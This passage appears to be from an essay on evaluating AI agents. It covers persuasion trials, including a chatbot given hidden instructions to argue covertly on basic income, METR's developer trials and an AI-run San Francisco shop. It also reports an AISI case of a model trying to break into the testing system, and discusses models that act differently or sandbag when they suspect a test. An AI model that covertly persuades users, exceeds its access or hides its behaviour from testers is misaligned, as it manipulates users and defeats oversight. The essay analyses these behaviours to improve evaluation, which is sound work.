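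On average, people who had talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more than the control group, who had a neutral chat, and people who had talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more. A charity that already employs canvassers should compare the AI with a canvasser, which puts the difference the AI makes at 14.7 pence per person rather than 21.3.

In three other experiments, the same researchers measured changes in people's opinions on British political questions. The AI moved opinions 4.6 points further on a 100-point scale than 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. After eight hours of coaching that included practice against the AI, the debaters were still 4.1 points behind.

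The researchers then tested how much of this advantage came from speed. The AI normally wrote 294 words per message in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' message length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters.

The AI's advantage therefore seems to come from how much it can say, not from better judgement about what to say. Writing 294 relevant words in a second is still an ability, and matching trained debaters at their own pace is impressive. But the experiment's rules may have widened the gap by preventing people from pasting in prepared text or typing while waiting for a reply. A professional with a file of ready-made paragraphs might do better.

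The effects also faded. About four and a half months later, the researchers offered the people in the donation experiment another £1 bonus and detected no effect of either the AI or the canvassers. In the opinion experiments, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months.

### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

Everyone in those experiments had agreed to a conversation, but outside a study, a persuader first has to get someone to listen. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a general-purpose chatbot and recruited American voters to use it for everyday tasks. After four weeks, they randomly divided 3,160 of the voters into three groups.

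In one group, the chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot for the same eight weeks. At the end, each person in one of these two groups also had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

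If support for a payment of $1,500 a month counts as a vote in favour, the covert arguments moved votes by about 1 percentage point in the intended direction, compared with 21 points for the open conversation. The 95% confidence interval for the covert effect ran from −1.6 to 3.7 points, so the effect might have been zero. On a more sensitive three-question scale, the covert effect was about a tenth as large as the open one.

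The chatbot had few chances to persuade anyone. It raised basic income in only 3.4% of the group's conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered the subject, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to create openings for it.

But lack of opportunity doesn't explain the whole gap. Being in the covert group raised a person's chance of hearing the assigned argument by 51 percentage points. Dividing the group's average effect by 0.51 gives the effect on those who heard it because of the experiment, which was still only about a fifth of the open conversation's effect. The covert remarks were shorter, with a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversations. Some of their effect may also have faded before the researchers measured it, whereas they measured the open conversation's effect immediately.

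In a separate experiment, both of the models behind the covert chatbot substantially changed people's views on basic income in one conversation. Making little difference is therefore poor evidence of low ability. The chatbot was more like the brilliant prisoner, who can do little because of her position.

The study may understate what a determined company could achieve, because the instructions were deliberately restrained and the researchers tried only one issue. But they paid participants to have at least ten conversations a week, which probably gave the chatbot more opportunities than it would normally get.

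### Programmers who thought AI was helping

METR ran a randomised trial in 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers supplied 246 real tasks from projects they knew well, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The developers had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20%. Without a control group, METR would have had to rely on those beliefs to estimate AI's effect.

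A benchmark wouldn't have revealed the problem either. It can show that a model repairs a fault, but an expert who knows the code could also do that. AI saves her time only if instructing the model and checking its work is quicker than doing the job herself. The same tools might have helped a beginner a great deal, so the trial measured their usefulness to particular people rather than the models' intelligence. The trial also used tools from early 2025, and the growth in time horizons since then suggests that today's tools are far more capable.

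In a follow-up that METR reported in February 2026, developers from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took 4% less. Neither figure was clearly different from zero. Such trials become harder to run as a tool becomes more useful, because fewer people will agree to work without it. By the time of the follow-up, many developers disliked working without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. AI probably helped most on the missing tasks, so the estimates probably understate the time it saved.

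### A shop with nothing to compare it with

Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI agents in real businesses, opened a shop in San Francisco in April 2026. According to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*, the AI in charge, Luna, had $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit. Luna forecast a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely.

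Schäfer reports in *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco* that after about four months, Andon Labs' shop had taken about $25,000 from 800 sales, while the computing for its AI had cost about $26,000. Just under $62,000 of the budget was left.

These figures show that the shop lost money, but not whether it lost more than it would have under a human manager. New shops often lose money while they buy stock and find customers, and some of the missing $38,000 may have been spent on stock that had not yet sold.

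Luna also had advantages that most managers lack. Some of the sales were probably to visitors curious about an AI-run shop. In *On Running a Real Business*, posted 13 days after the opening, Luna wrote that novelty brings people in once.

The staff also corrected some of Luna's decisions. Luna planned to leave prices off the goods, so customers would have had to telephone it to ask for them, but the staff added price labels. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes one of them, Felix Carson, as saying, "It's almost like I'm running the store". If the shop had made a profit, Carson might have deserved much of the credit.

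Luna's individual decisions are better evidence of its ability than the bank balance. It charged $48 for a book whose label underneath showed a regular price of $25. It also failed to get permits for the awning and the sign, and Carson thought a person would have gotten them long before. A poor location or a slow season wouldn't explain these mistakes.

In *when an ai agent opens a new store*, Backlund, one of the company's founders, says that Luna can do each of the basic tasks but may lack something more strategic. If so, a benchmark of separate tasks, such as placing an order or writing a job advertisement, would overstate how well Luna can run a shop.

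Other AI-run businesses have had similar results. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) reports that none of its earlier agents made a meaningful profit, even though its staff regularly stepped in. Tuutti (2026) reports in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* that the AI's computing costs match or exceed the café's takings on many days. Repeated losses make bad luck a less likely explanation, but they don't show how people would have done in the same circumstances.

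A fair comparison would need many businesses. Slashdot reports that Andon Labs has opened a waiting list for software that lets an AI run a company. If Andon Labs gave early access to randomly chosen applicants, those still waiting could serve as a control group.

### What to report besides a success rate

Many evaluations cannot include a randomised trial with people, but testers can still report more than one number. For the eight rooms, the table shows the two earlier success rates and a third from another test. In that test, the tester again asks mostly for room 1, but swaps the far ends of corridors 1 and 3 and gives the contestants time to adapt.

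| | Mostly room 1 | All rooms equally often | Mostly room 1, corridors swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stone | 83.8% | 12.5% | 2.3% |
| Always takes corridor 1 | 90% | 12.5% | 1.4% |
| Random | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| Steering | 80% | 80% | 80% |

The easiest addition to a success rate is the score of a program that does nothing or acts at random, because it usually takes only one extra run. Zhu and colleagues used such a baseline to discover that empty responses could beat GPT-4o on airline tasks. In the shop, rent aside, a manager that left the $100,000 in the bank would have finished with more money than Luna, though it would never have built a business. The weakness of this measurement is that reasonable baselines can give very different scores. In the first column, doing nothing scores 83.8% and acting at random scores 12.5%.

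Testers can also give the agent different goals in the same setting. Velez and colleagues did something similar with chatbots that argued for basic income with its opponents and against it with its supporters. The open conversation moved both groups in the intended direction, which is evidence that the instructions determined which way opinions moved. Testing eight goals takes about eight times as many runs as testing one, and each goal needs its own scoring rule. The results can also mislead if the agent refuses some goals. For example, a model may refuse to write a scam email even though it is able to write one.

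Testers can see whether an agent copes when its usual method stops working by changing the environment, such as by moving a file, withdrawing a tool or altering a rule. They have to build each altered version and check that the task is still possible, which can take more work than the extra runs. A lower score may mean only that the new version is harder, and an agent that copes with one change may fail after another. Testers should also report how long the agent had to adapt, since even the steering agent does badly just after the swap.

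Records of time, money, computing and human help are fairly easy to keep, and they can change how well an agent appears to have done. Luna's sales look less impressive beside its computing bill, and the AI's lead over the debaters disappeared when it had to write as slowly and briefly as they did. But these resources have no natural common unit that would let us add a dollar to an hour of Carson's time. Prices also change, so the cost of a run may soon be out of date. Human help is the easiest resource to miss, because staff who quietly ignore a bad instruction may leave no record of their help.

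The agent's effects outside its task are the hardest thing to report. Velez and colleagues asked people about the chatbot as well as about basic income. Those in the covert group were slightly more likely to think it was trying to persuade them, and less willing to recommend it or keep using it. Testers can look for such effects in surveys, system logs and recordings, but this takes many hours, and nobody can list every possible effect in advance. Testers also need a control group to tell which changes would have happened without the agent.

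### What a safety test can miss

A task score can miss influence unrelated to the tested goal. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a cybersecurity test that staff had accidentally made impossible. One model wrote code and ran it on an outside service to try to get into AISI's testing system. The attempt set off a security alert but did no damage. If the testers had recorded only whether the model solved the task, it would have scored zero, the same as a model that gave up.

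AISI used an automated monitor to find other cases of cheating, and checked the monitor against examples that people had identified. It treats the counts as minimums because the monitor may have missed some cases.

Covert persuasion would be just as easy to miss. A benchmark of programming questions would give the chatbot no reason to mention basic income, so its hidden instructions might never affect the score. Velez and colleagues suggest that independent auditors could look for changes in how chatbots answer the same questions. If each ordinary conversation had a 3.4% chance of prompting an argument about basic income, an auditor who replayed 100 of them would have a 97% chance of seeing at least one. She would also have to compare the answers with those of the unmodified chatbot, because an ordinary chatbot may mention basic income too.

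Measuring control can reveal influence of this kind even when the tester hasn't guessed what the agent is trying to do. But control scores can raise false alarms, as when weak models scored well on effective empowerment by producing many different error messages. Bits also don't measure how much an outcome matters. Choosing which of 1,000 candles to stock can carry about 10 bits, while deciding whether to dismiss an employee, as Luna reportedly did in August, carries at most one.

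A safety tester could use a high control score to decide where to look, then judge the actual effects separately. Judging the effects requires people to decide what counts as harm, something that measures of control were partly meant to avoid. It would still be a mistake to ignore steps that look harmless in themselves, such as obtaining a password.

### When a model suspects a test

Both kinds of score can mislead if a model behaves differently because it suspects a test. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that a recent model very often considered that it might be in a test of its alignment, meaning whether its behaviour matches what its developers intend. This doesn't prove that the model changed its behaviour, but it makes good results harder to interpret.

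Suppose a model breaks a safety rule in 10% of runs when it doesn't suspect a test, and never when it does. If it suspects a test in 90% of test runs, testers will see it break the rule 1% of the time. If it suspects a test in only 10% of its ordinary runs, it will break the rule in 9% of them. Running more of the same tests wouldn't correct the underestimate.

Ability scores could be too high or too low. A model might try harder when it predicts that it is being observed, or deliberately do badly to hide what it can do. Giving it new goals wouldn't necessarily fix this, because it might pursue every goal it is given during the test and ignore some of them later.

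Testers could use random assignment here too, by giving the model the same task many times and including signs of a test, such as an obviously invented company, in a random half of the runs. The difference in its behaviour between the two sets of runs would estimate the effect of those signs. If the model suspects a test even without them, the difference will understate the effect of suspicion.

Ordinary use gives a model fewer signs that it might be in a test. With the users' permission, testers could review records of real work to measure how often the model breaks a rule. To measure what difference the model makes, they would also need the company to handle some randomly chosen jobs without it.
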